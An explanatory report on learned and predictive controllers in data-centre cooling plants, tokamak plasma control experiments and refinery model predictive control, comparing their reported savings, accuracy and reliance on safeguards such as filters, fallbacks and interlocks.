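To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the program and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours of data after each switch so that one controller's effects were not attributed to the other. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. This is a much stronger design than a comparison with a plant's past performance, because both controllers ran on the same equipment under roughly the same conditions.

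The program used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for the trial, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. Some of the savings came from the temperature setpoint for water leaving the cooling towers, which the rules kept fixed and the program often lowered. This increased the towers' energy use but saved more energy at the chillers.

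The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the machines ran near capacity and there was less to optimize. The savings also grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the program had more data, because they had fixed faults in the software, or because autumn weather allowed larger savings. They could not distinguish between these explanations, which might also apply to the improvement at Google.

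The optimizer saved energy while keeping sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some of the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and breaking one of these did not bring the system close to an accident. The comparison therefore shows how well the optimizer kept to normal operation, but little about how it would behave near real danger.

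### What people and the building system contributed

The filter works only if the predictions depend on the proposed action, and in early versions they often did not. Trane's rules always gave the same command in the same situation, and many commands never changed in the historical data. The networks could therefore predict well from the sensor readings alone, and ignored the action. A network that does this makes the same forecast for every candidate action, so the filter accepts or rejects them all. Only the limits on actions and the checks outside the program would then have protected the plant from a bad choice.

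The team found the fault, which ordinary measures of accuracy had missed, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. For example, the plant's records showed that two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot. The team eventually collected a few dozen such relationships and used a combined score on these tests as the main criterion for whether to deploy a new model.

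To improve the predictions, people chose 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and gave each part of the networks only the inputs relevant to its predictions. Even then, the networks didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. To address this, the team trained only on data recorded while the program was in control and discarded about ten times as much data recorded under the rules.

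The team also used hand-written rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, instead of the networks to set the number of chillers, the decision with the longest consequences. To protect the chillers from frequent starts and stops, they could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. A program deciding whether to turn one off would have had to predict whether the others could cope for that long, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. This is the short-horizon problem from the previous section, where an allowed move can leave no allowed move later.

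Setting the limits took a lot of work. The building managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, so at times the program had no permitted action. The team traced these conflicts and worked with Trane to fix them. Several times, the team also found that the old controller was taking an action the program would have chosen if its limits had allowed it, and Trane helped relax those limits. The final limits therefore depended partly on what the old controller was already doing without trouble.

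When the team went through the data with Trane, it found stuck sensors, impossible readings, and some readings in different units from the limits that applied to them. A unit mismatch can disable a limit completely. For example, water at 10°C (50°F) exceeds an upper limit of 45°F, but a program that compares the number 10 with 45 will accept it.

Outside the program, the plant still had the building management system's checks and the automatic return to Trane's rules. The rules sometimes took over. Luo and colleagues say they found some data faults only because the program had lost control of the plant. They do not report how many times the rules took over or how often the building management system changed an action.

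The trials also did not include ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Three months was too short to run each version through a range of weather and loads. The trials therefore compare the whole system, including the hand-written rules and revised limits, with Trane's controller. They can't show whether the ensemble margin prevented any breaches, or whether the building system would have caught them anyway.

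### The miscalibrated sensor

The mismatched sensors described earlier show how hard it can be to assign credit even for a single decision. The program had learned to set the chiller to 47°F to reach the supply pipe's 45°F limit. A setpoint of 45°F would have produced a reading of 43°F in the pipe, colder than necessary.

Luo and colleagues count this among the program's improvements over the rules. But if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, part of the saving came from compensating for a maintenance problem, and a technician could have given the rules the same benefit by recalibrating the sensor.

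The learned correction could also become a hazard once someone fixed the sensor. Sensors drift, and Luo and colleagues show that readings jumped sharply after the chiller sensors were recalibrated. If the program kept correcting for a 2°F difference after such a repair, its 47°F setpoint would produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit, even though the setpoint was within its permitted range. Because the program retrained daily on all its data so far, the old readings would outnumber the new ones for some time. During that time, the plant would depend on the check that returned control to the rules after a large enough breach, and that check would work only if the pipe sensor was accurate.

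### Learning from records in a production data centre

Luo and colleagues let their program explore on working plants, which many operators would not accept. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* says that exploring safely is particularly difficult for reinforcement learning at supercomputing sites. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimizer, and recommends checking explicitly that its proposals are safe and plausible.

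One alternative is offline RL, which learns a policy entirely from existing records. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. They trained the policy on 15 to 20 months of records from each room. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speed and water-valve opening of the units that blow cold air between the servers.

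Unlike the program in the Trane trials, this one did not search through candidates and reject those that would break a limit. A policy network produced one set of commands, and the designers relied on penalties during training to keep it within the temperature limits. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, the penalty was proportional to

ln(1 + exp(temperature − threshold))

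The penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above it. It therefore begins before the threshold is reached and rises by about one for each degree well beyond it. A second penalty of the same form applied to the air leaving each unit. Both were soft constraints, so a large enough energy saving could in principle have outweighed them.

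The reward also penalized valve opening and the cube of the fan speed, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. A fan at 80% of full speed needs about half the power. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves slightly, which kept the cooling the same while using less electricity.

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21% in more than 2,000 hours of tests during 2024, with no breach of any safety or operating limit. The savings are in the air units' energy use relative to the servers', and exclude the chillers and pumps that supplied the cold water. In one room, the air units' energy use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' to 3.4% at best. Opening the valves could have shifted some energy use to the water system, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature when the policy took over each room.

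The largest savings, 21% in one room and 20% in the other, come from runs of one to two days in autumn, which the team compared with ordinary PID control on two days in May. In a longer test, which gives firmer evidence, the policy ran four air units for 14 days, and PID controllers then ran the same units for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. Both controllers kept the cold aisles below the 25°C threshold, so the policy did no worse than PID on safety in this trial.

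Here too, safeguards outside the policy provided some of the protection. The team first tested candidate policies on old data and inspected their outputs without sending them to the equipment. The data centre's operator then let the policy control only four units in each room, while PID controllers ran the rest and could compensate for some of its mistakes. The operator allowed six units, and then all of them, only after the earlier tests had gone well. In operation, the software averaged each command with the previous four, which prevented abrupt changes but meant that a new command took 20 minutes to have its full effect. The software sent the averaged commands directly to the air units, and Zhan and colleagues describe no separate filter that could have replaced an unsafe command.

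Because breaches would be unacceptable in a production data centre, the team compared its policy with other controllers on a small testbed of 22 servers and one air unit, with a stricter limit of 22°C. Each controller ran for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the other learned controllers used little energy but often let the cold aisle exceed the limit, while the team's policy always kept it within the limit. Since all the controllers ran on the same equipment under the same loads, this is direct evidence that the choice of optimizer can affect safety. If a filter had been correcting their commands, the difference might have appeared as more frequent interventions instead of breaches.

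The team also multiplied the penalty on cold-aisle temperature by five and by ten. The temperature stayed within the limit in every version, and energy use changed little, so the original penalty was apparently large enough for these conditions. The team did not report results for a smaller penalty, which would have shown how close the policy was to exceeding the limit to save energy.

A filter may be the better choice where operators can implement one. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a method that first trains a policy to imitate an existing controller, then corrects any unsafe actions the policy proposes. The method led to far fewer temperature breaches than one that relied on reward penalties, and still saved substantial power.

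### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Meta instead trained its program in a simulator. Meta (2022) explained that experiments on a live data centre are risky because a single miscalculation could cause problems such as a loss of power. Its engineers built a physics-based model of the building and its cooling equipment, where they could test both learned policies and MPC.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a program that starts from a situation in the real records, tries many actions in a simulator and keeps those with the best results. It then trains a policy to choose similar actions. Engineers can also simulate weather and loads the data centre has never experienced, which a program trained only on records cannot learn about directly.

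These data centres cool their servers with outside air. When necessary, the building system warms the air with exhaust heat from the servers, or cools and humidifies it with a water mist. The learned policy sets only the target for how much air the fans supply. Ordinary control loops in the building system still keep temperature and humidity within fixed ranges of 65 to 85°F and 13% to 80% relative humidity. The policy can't change those ranges, but it can set the airflow target too low, which would let heat build up around the servers.

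In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy cut supply-fan energy by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. If fan power follows the cube law that Zhan and colleagues use, a 20% saving needs only about 7% less air, so the policy may have stayed fairly close to the old settings. Meta reports that temperatures never went out of specification, but does not make clear whether this covers the whole pilot or only the period in its chart.

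Zhan and colleagues argue that policies trained in simulators are hardly usable in real data centres, because no simulator matches the building closely enough. Meta's pilot is evidence against such a general claim. However, Meta's task is much easier, because its policy chooses one airflow target, while the policy in China set as many as 22 fan speeds and valve openings in a room with complicated temperature patterns. A simulator that is good enough for Meta's task might not be good enough for the harder one.

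According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the controller beyond the pilot to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, so the pilot's results do not cover them. Meta still quotes the pilot's savings of 20% and 4%.

### How far the results can be compared

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. The trials support this warning because each percentage refers to a different quantity.

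| Trial | What the program set | Comparison | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Nothing directly; it advised operators | Recommendations off | Up to 40% of cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Cooling equipment | Past performance | 12%, later about 30%, of energy per unit of cooling |
| Luo and colleagues | Chiller-plant settings | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |
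| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves of air units | PID control at similar server loads | 14–21% of air-unit energy relative to server energy |
| Meta | Airflow target | Earlier airflow control | 20% of supply-fan energy |

The safety claims are even harder to compare, because the teams tracked different limits. Luo and colleagues monitored 24 limits on sensor readings and reported breaches by both controllers. Meta's claim concerns temperature, and Google does not list its limits. A team that checks more limits, or sets them closer to normal operation, will find more breaches even if its plant is just as safe. In every case, the people who built or ran the controller also reported the results, and none published how often the outer safeguards were triggered.

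## Experiments on tokamaks

Most of the cooling programs acted every few minutes, which gave their backups time to take over. A tokamak controller has to act thousands of times a second, because an uncontrolled plasma can reach the wall within milliseconds. Several research groups have nevertheless let learned policies control real plasmas, for between a tenth of a second and about three seconds.

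### Current, position and shape

A tokamak's magnetic controller changes the voltages on the coils around the vessel to regulate the plasma's position, the shape of its cross-section and the electric current that flows through it around the ring. No sensor measures position or shape directly, so the controller has to infer them from magnetic measurements.

The best-known experiment took place on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) explains how engineers usually control the plasma. Engineers calculate a schedule of coil currents in advance, then add separate PID controllers for the plasma's current, vertical position and radial position. An outer loop estimates the plasma's shape in real time and corrects it. This usually works, but each new target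 shape requires a lot of redesign.

Many target shapes are taller than they are wide, because a tall plasma holds its heat better. The ratio of height to width is the elongation. To stretch the plasma, coils above and below pull on it. If it drifts upward, the pull from above grows and the pull from below weakens, so the plasma keeps moving up. Without control, a small displacement grows exponentially:

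displacement after time t = initial displacement × e^(γt)

In the TCV experiments, the growth rate γ was about 150 per second at an elongation of 1.44 and more than 1,400 per second at 1.9. With exponential growth, a 1 mm displacement would reach 10 cm in about 31 milliseconds at the lower rate and 3.3 milliseconds at the higher one.

A plasma that drifts into the wall disrupts. Its heat goes into the wall, and its collapsing current drives currents through the metal vessel. Because those currents flow in a strong magnetic field, they exert forces on the structure.

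A disruption is generally worse in a larger machine. If one tokamak is twice as large as another in every dimension and holds plasma at the same pressure, it stores eight times as much heat but has only four times the wall area. Each square metre of wall then receives twice as much heat in a disruption. The forces on the machine also increase with the plasma current and the magnetic field. The currents in the TCV experiments were at most about 150,000 amperes, while large tokamaks run at over a million. A small research machine may therefore survive many disruptions of a kind that could damage a power plant.

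The Chinese company ENN runs EXL-50U, a compact tokamak with a plasma ring less than a metre in radius. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that even in a machine this small, losing vertical control of a high-performance plasma could threaten the structure.

Disruptions are also common under conventional control. Xing and colleagues report that 95 of 251 EXL-50U discharges (38%) in one recent series disrupted, and that loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions. They also cite a ten-year survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where the rate fell from about 15% to below 4% as operators improved how they ran discharges. Operating practice can therefore change the disruption rate severalfold, which makes it hard to judge a controller by comparing disruption rates across machines.

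### How DeepMind trained its controller

Degrave and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced the separate controllers with one neural network. They first specified objectives for the plasma, such as carrying a certain current or keeping its boundary on a series of target points. For each objective, they converted the difference between the actual and target values to a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores into a single reward for each time step.

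A plain average would let the policy make up for a badly placed plasma with a very accurate current. The team therefore used formulas that give the most weight to the worst score. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe one such formula in a follow-up project at DeepMind. With equal weights on two scores a and b, it is:

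reward = (a × e^(αa) + b × e^(αb)) / (e^(αa) + e^(αb))

If α is −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.33, whereas their average is 0.6. Increasing the 0.3 to 0.4 raises the reward to 0.44, but increasing the 0.9 to 1 adds nothing. The policy therefore gains most by improving its lowest score.

The team trained the policy in a simulator that modelled the plasma, the coils and the currents in the vessel. They ran 5,000 copies in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. Each simulated run started from a plasma reconstructed from an earlier TCV experiment, and most runs lasted up to one second.

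No one can predict exactly how a real plasma will behave, so the simulator varied the plasma's properties between runs. At the start of each run, it drew new values from experimentally based ranges for the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and how strongly its current was concentrated at the centre. The policy did not receive these values, so it had to learn to work across the full ranges. The simulator also added sensor noise, delays and errors in the power supplies.

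Certain conditions ended a simulated run at once and gave the policy a large penalty. The team used them to teach the policy operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, and some of the conditions corresponded to the criteria for a disruption. A policy trained for long enough would tend to avoid these conditions.

The team used the same method to keep the policy out of some conditions that it knew the simulator modelled badly, where the policy might learn tricks that would fail on the real machine. It called this use of penalties and early endings "learned-region avoidance". In one such condition, the power supply could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction and the requested voltage was too low. After the team discouraged currents near zero in training, the policy learned to apply more voltage as the current crossed zero.

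The team trained two networks. A large one, the critic, estimated the future reward of each action, and the team used it only in the simulator. The policy network that ran on TCV had to be small because it had 50 microseconds to read the sensors and compute its commands. Before each deployment, the team checked that the compiled policy always met this deadline.

### What happened on TCV

A conventional controller formed each plasma and held its position and current. The policy network took over at a preset time, which was 0.0872 seconds into the discharge in the basic test. It then read 92 measurements and set the voltages on all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The team did not retrain the network on data from the real machine.

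In the basic test, the policy raised the plasma current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm vertically and changed the shape of its lower edge. It then reversed these changes and reduced the current to 70,000 amperes so that the discharge could end safely. The team considered 5,000 amperes and 2 cm to be reasonable targets for accuracy. The policy met both in this test and in four harder ones:

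| Plasma | Typical error in current (amperes) | Typical error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 620 | 0.75 |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1,200 | 1.6 |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2,600 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape ("negative triangularity") | 3,500 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 500 | 0.65 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give large deviations extra weight. The shape estimates are typically accurate to about 1 cm, so small differences between the rows mean little.

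The team also held two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel for 200 milliseconds while raising the current in both. To train the policy for this, they changed the starting conditions in the simulator and wrote a new reward. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have achieved this too, but only after a lot of design work.

These experiments are strong evidence that a policy trained entirely in a simulator can control a real, unstable plasma, but much weaker evidence that it can do so reliably. The team trained policies for particular experiments and presented the results as demonstrations, without reporting a failure rate. In one repeatability check, they ran the same policy in two discharges and found similar performance before the extra heating began in one of them.

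Some of the policies also settled slightly off target. Tracey and colleagues reduced this error by giving the policy the current error and its running total, which a PID controller also uses. In simulation, their changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65% and cut the time to learn a new task to a third or less. They report that new experiments on TCV confirmed the simulated results. As in the first experiments, their policies took over after a conventional start-up.

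### Learned limits and machine protection

On the real machine, the network did not check its commands against the limits used in training. The conditions that ended a run existed only in the simulator, and Tracey and colleagues note that the controller does not compute the reward during deployment. The deployed network had usually avoided those conditions in training, but it had no built-in check for them.

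The TCV policy's safeguard was weaker than the internal constraints in the Trane cooling trials, because the policy produced a single set of voltages, with no alternatives to compare. If the plasma had entered a state that training had not covered, nothing in the policy itself would have kept the plasma within the limits.

Even within the range of its training, the policy may give too little weight to problems further in the future. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step counts for 1% less than the one before. At 10,000 steps a second, a penalty 10 milliseconds away has 37% of its full weight, and one 50 milliseconds away has less than 1%. This is enough time to account for a vertical instability that grows in a few milliseconds. But a slower problem, such as a coil current that rises towards its limit over a tenth of a second, would barely affect the choice of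 action at first.

The power supplies set a hard limit on the voltage, but this does little to protect the plasma. An elongated plasma becomes unstable without active control, so a controller could lose it by repeatedly commanding zero volts, which is within the limit.

Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", despite being trained to avoid the conditions associated with them. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption, they recommend a separate layer of machine protection, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock system.

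Such a fallback would have to act very quickly. At the highest growth rate on TCV, a displacement would double about every half a millisecond, or five control steps. A fallback that waited for the plasma to move several centimetres might be too late, even if it could have held the plasma easily a millisecond earlier. In these experiments, a conventional controller passed a calm plasma to the policy, but a fallback would have to take over a disturbed plasma from the policy.

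### DIII-D

Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, brought the method to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe policies that replaced the usual shape controller near the end of discharges that served other experiments. The team tested the policies late so that most of the other research would already be done if a policy lost the plasma.

The policy sent each of 18 shaping coils a command between −10 and +10 every 250 microseconds. The command set how much of the available voltage reached the coil. A separate PID loop, running five times as fast, could still stabilize the plasma's vertical position and add its commands to the policy's.

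In the second discharge, the team let the policy control the plasma for three seconds instead of half a second, longer than any run in training. Partway through, they switched off the fast vertical loop, and control was no worse for the rest of the discharge. The policy apparently didn't need the loop in this plasma, but one discharge is not enough to tell how often it would be needed in others.

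The same discharge had stronger heating than the one on which the team had based its training. The policy kept the centre of the plasma on target, but it used 15% less total coil current than the reference and the plasma swelled, so its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. A record of the plasma's centre alone would not have shown this loss of margin. Subbotin and colleagues report no damage or loss of control.

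The team then trained new policies on a wider range of plasma pressures, using measured temperatures and densities. Without any new limit or filter, these policies kept the overall shape error within 1.5 cm and the error in the centre's position within 1 cm, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the plasma's position.

For one of the new policies, the average error in shape was below 1.2 cm in most cases. The statistics cover 11 discharges, but the team used only the last 100 milliseconds of each period under the policy, to exclude transient effects. The figures therefore measure how well the policies held a settled plasma and leave out the moments after a takeover, when a failure may be more likely. An important point on the boundary, where the magnetic field within the cross-section falls to zero, was typically about 4 cm too high or too low.

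Subbotin and colleagues do not describe what would have happened if a policy had lost control. They suggest a design for future power plants, which will run in a narrower range of conditions than research machines. Engineers would define normal operation as the range covered in the policy's training, and the plant would activate its machine protection whenever the plasma left that range. This resembles Simplex, except that the switch depends on where the learned policy is expected to work, not on where the fallback works. A plasma could therefore be within the policy's range but already too unstable for the fallback to bring under control.

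The company's later work moves some fault tolerance into the policy. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a single policy on 120 plasma shapes from past DIII-D experiments, with a new target every quarter of a second. In each simulated run, every magnetic sensor had a 30% chance of being missing. The aim was a policy that could work with the remaining sensors, without a backup controller or a rule for switching controllers.

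In simulation, the policy held an unfamiliar shape with an average error of 2 cm. The error rose to about 5 cm for some extreme shapes, where the power supplies were close to their limits. On DIII-D itself, the policy commanded the coils during two manoeuvres that changed the plasma's shape.

A missing sensor is easier to handle than a misleading one. In training, Sorokin and colleagues replaced each missing reading with that sensor's average. For experiments on DIII-D, staff identified the faulty sensors before the discharge, and the list stayed fixed throughout. A sensor that got stuck at a plausible but wrong value during the discharge would give the policy quite different input from one already marked as missing. Training with missing sensors might help in that case, but an independent check is still needed.

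### EXL-50U

In August 2026, two groups reported experiments on EXL-50U that divided control between learned policies and conventional controllers in opposite ways. Xing and colleagues used a learned policy for fast vertical control. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to control the plasma current and radial position, and left the fast vertical loop to a PID controller.

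The reward that Xing and colleagues used was very simple:

reward = previous distance from the target height − present distance

Moving the plasma from 8 mm away from its target to 5 mm away earned the policy 3 mm of reward, and moving it back lost the same amount. In training, the policy could command between −180 and +180 volts, and a run ended if the plasma was 5 cm from the target. The team trained the policy on a model of one earlier discharge, then froze the policy.

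The policy controlled the plasma on the machine only during a set window, and the ordinary control system ran it before and after. Xing and colleagues report stable control within the window in more than ten discharges. For seven of these discharges, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under the PID controller with the first 100 under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both controllers, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven.

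This comparison tests both controllers on the same plasma, which removes many differences between discharges. But the PID controller always went first, so the policy always started with a plasma already under control. The team also chose a period when the plasma current was nearly constant. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the current was falling. The plasma drifted off target and its oscillations grew, because the model used in training no longer matched it. The ordinary controller took over again when the window ended.

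The limited window was a safeguard because it restricted when and for how long the policy could act during the discharge. Xing and colleagues do not say whether any takeovers failed. The 38% disruption rate covers whole discharges from a different series, so a few short windows cannot show whether the policy would raise or lower it.

Guo and colleagues kept their policy in control for longer, up to 650 milliseconds. Before each discharge, they chose either PID or the learned policy. If they chose the policy, they passed control to it over 10 milliseconds once the plasma was steady. The policy set six voltages every millisecond, each within the range of its power supply. It was too slow to control the vertical instability, which had caused most of the disruptions in the other series, so the conventional loop suppressed it.

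In one pair of discharges, the policy's average error in radial position was 5 mm, compared with 16 mm for PID. Both had an average error in current of about 6,000 amperes, but the policy's largest error was 32,000 amperes, compared with 19,000 for PID. Policies trained for a plasma that touches the inner wall could not fully sustain one in the more demanding shape that reactors are expected to use.

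The policy also met its objective in an unexpected way. It relied heavily on one pair of coils that was effective at moving the plasma radially, and reduced the current in another pair that mainly controls vertical position. Guo and colleagues warn that this could reduce the margin of vertical stability in a high-performance plasma. The reward measured how close the plasma was to its target current and position, but had no term for how hard it would be to keep there. The policy was therefore not penalized for making control harder for the fast PID loop, as long as the loop still worked.

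Although the PID loop was outside the policy, the policy could change the plasma that the loop had to stabilize. If engineers test such a loop with a conventional controller and then switch to a learned one, the test may overstate how much protection the loop provides.

Guo and colleagues say that their policy has no hard safety guarantees for coil currents, voltages or the plasma's operating limits, and that the device therefore needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock system.

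The machine experiments gave the policies quite different amounts of responsibility:

| Experiment | What the policy controlled | Commands per second | Longest period described | Fast vertical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues, TCV | All 19 control coils | 10,000 | About 0.9 s | The policy |
| Subbotin and colleagues, DIII-D | 18 shaping coils | 4,000 | 3 s | PID, switched off during one discharge |
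| Xing and colleagues, EXL-50U | Vertical position only | 10,000 in simulation | 0.2 s | The policy |
| Guo and colleagues, EXL-50U | Current and radial position | 1,000 | 0.65 s | PID |

TCV gave a learned policy the most complete control, although a conventional controller still started the plasma.

### A simulation that counted failures

Learned control has spread to several other machines and tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists magnetic control on the Chinese tokamaks EAST and HL-3. It also cites a 2024 experiment on DIII-D in which Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to avoid a tearing instability, a disturbance that breaks up the plasma's magnetic structure. The optimizer's own task there included keeping the plasma stable.

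Their own study, from October 2026, ran entirely in a simulator of EAST. The policy started with a small plasma and had to increase its current and density, enlarge it, pull it away from the inner wall and hold a new shape until 1.2 seconds had passed. This is much harder than holding a plasma that a conventional controller has already prepared, but a conventional controller again handled the vertical instability.

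The team tested one policy on 1,024 combinations of targets, spread evenly over the range it had trained on. The policy formed the required shape in 86% of the runs, held it for at least half a second in 67%, and held it to the end in 58%.

The remaining 42% is not a disruption rate, because the simulator also ended a run if the plasma strayed too far from its targets, for example if its current was off by more than 50,000 amperes. Some targets may also have been impossible to reach. Only 28% of the runs with a target above 300,000 amperes lasted to the end, and Adishchev and colleagues believe that part of this range is out of reach without extra heating.

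The result is still a useful check on the record from real machines, where researchers chose targets they expected to work, often close to an earlier discharge, and mostly published the successful windows. In this test, the targets came from a fixed sampling scheme, and every run counted toward the result. A policy can look reliable in a few chosen discharges and still fail often across the range of tasks it was trained for.

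The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Adishchev and colleagues call targets below 300,000 amperes reliably reachable, and the policy formed the required shape in at least 98% of those runs. But in more than a quarter of them, it failed to hold that shape to the end. They consider the policy good enough for planning experiments but not yet suitable for controlling a tokamak in real time.

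## The long record of model predictive control in industrial plants

In the longest tokamak test, a learned policy controlled the plasma for three seconds. Refineries have used predictive controllers since 1973, but companies have published little evidence of how much the optimizers themselves contributed to safety.

### From two companies to thousands of plants

By the early 1960s, control theorists could calculate the best way to control a plant if they had an accurate linear model of it. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) explains that this theory had little effect on refineries and chemical plants, partly because it generally ignored the limits near which refineries make the most money. Many plant engineers were also unfamiliar with the theory or thought it impractical.

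Two groups in industry independently made model predictive control (MPC) work on operating plants, after other researchers had published the basic idea. Jacques Richalet and his colleagues in France wrote a program called IDCOM ("Identification and Command"), and engineers at Shell Oil developed Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC). Both programs were first applied in 1973.

Both programs used models that engineers had fitted to tests on the plant. For DMC, they changed one input at a time and recorded how each output responded. Suppose opening a valve by one notch raises a temperature by 1°C after a minute, 3°C after two minutes and 4°C from then on. If an operator opens the valve by one notch now and another in a minute, the program adds the two responses and predicts a rise of 4°C after two minutes and 8°C in the end. The early programs handled limits in a makeshift way. In 1983, Shell's engineers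 described a version that included the limits explicitly in the optimization problem.

Richalet's group reported savings of $150,000 a year at a refinery column and $220,000 a year at a plastics plant. They pointed out that steadier control earns little by itself, and that the money comes from moving the setpoint closer to a limit. If a furnace must not exceed 500°C and its temperature swings by 10°C either way, the setpoint can be no higher than 490°C. If a better controller cuts the swing to 3°C, the company can raise the setpoint to 497°C. The furnace still peaks at 500°C, so the company gains production but no extra safety margin.

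By 1999, vendors reported more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control, over twice as many as in a survey about five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of the applications they classified. The largest controller managed 603 outputs with 283 inputs at a plant that makes olefins, the raw materials for many plastics. Qin and Badgwell warn that the total is rough because each vendor decided what counted as one application, which could be an entire chemical plant or an engine controller sold in thousands of cars. The total also leaves out many systems that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont installed themselves.

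Undated AIChE slides estimate that there are tens of thousands of model predictive control (MPC) applications worldwide, still mostly in oil and petrochemicals. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) calls MPC the most successful technology in advanced process control, although PID loops still dominate most applications.

In a survey of specialists by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), 62% rated the current impact of MPC as high, compared with 91% for PID control (Samad, 2018, *IFAC Industry Committee*). For the future, which IFAC (2019) defines as five years ahead, 85% expected MPC to have a high impact. The survey had only about 66 respondents, 34 of whom had experience in the process industries, where MPC is most common. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that these industries are also the best-represented sector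 on the committee that ran the survey. The results show that specialists value MPC, but they don't measure how many plants use it or how much of the time it is switched on.

### How a commercial controller chooses its moves

Each time it runs, a commercial controller starts by comparing each measurement with its earlier prediction and adding the difference to its forecasts. If it predicted 150°C and the sensor reads 152°C, it raises its whole temperature forecast by 2°C. This correction assumes the sensor is right. Qin and Badgwell found that most products could detect a sensor that had failed completely, but generally missed one that had drifted but still gave plausible readings.

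The program next works out which valves it can use and which measurements it should control. If a valve is already fully open, for example, the program can only close it. It also has to watch for measurements that respond to the valves in almost the same way. Suppose two temperatures depend on two valves like this:

first temperature change = u₁ + u₂

second temperature change = u₁ + 1.01 × u₂

To raise the first temperature by 1°C without changing the second, the program would have to move one valve by +101 units and the other by −100. These large, opposing moves would upset the plant, and a small error in the model would ruin the result. Some products therefore give up controlling such temperatures separately, while others penalize large moves.

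The program then solves two optimization problems. A steady-state optimizer picks the point where the plant should settle, usually the most profitable one within the limits. A dynamic layer plans the moves to get it there.

Every product in the survey put hard limits on valve positions and on how far the valves could move in one step. Most treated limits on outputs such as temperature as soft, though a few also offered hard output limits. Two of these ranked the limits by importance, so that the program could drop the least important when it could not satisfy them all. Engineers had to use hard output limits with care because they can make the controller unstable in some processes.

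### How profit drives a plant to its limits

A small example with invented numbers shows how the steady-state optimizer chooses its target. A distillation column uses steam to separate a liquid feed into products. The optimizer sets the feed F and the steam S, both in tonnes per hour, and its model is:

impurity = 500 + 5F − 25S (parts per million)

pressure drop = F + 5S (millibars)

profit = 50F − 30S (dollars per hour)

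More feed makes the product less pure, and more steam makes it purer. Both raise the pressure drop across the column, and if it gets too high, liquid can no longer drain down properly. The impurity must stay at or below 500, the pressure drop at or below 200, and the feed at or above 60. The allowed region is a triangle with these corners:

| Feed | Steam | Impurity | Pressure drop | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
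| 60 | 12 | 500 | 120 | $2,640 |
| 60 | 28 | 100 | 200 | $2,160 |
| 100 | 20 | 500 | 200 | $4,400 |

Suppose an operator has been running the column by hand at a feed of 80 and steam of 18. The impurity is 450, the pressure drop is 170 and the profit is $3,460 an hour. Each extra tonne of feed adds $50 of profit, so the optimizer raises the feed until the impurity reaches its limit, at a feed of 90. From there, every five extra tonnes of feed require one extra tonne of steam, but together they still add $220. The optimizer keeps raising both until the pressure drop also reaches its limit, at a feed of 100 and steam of 20.

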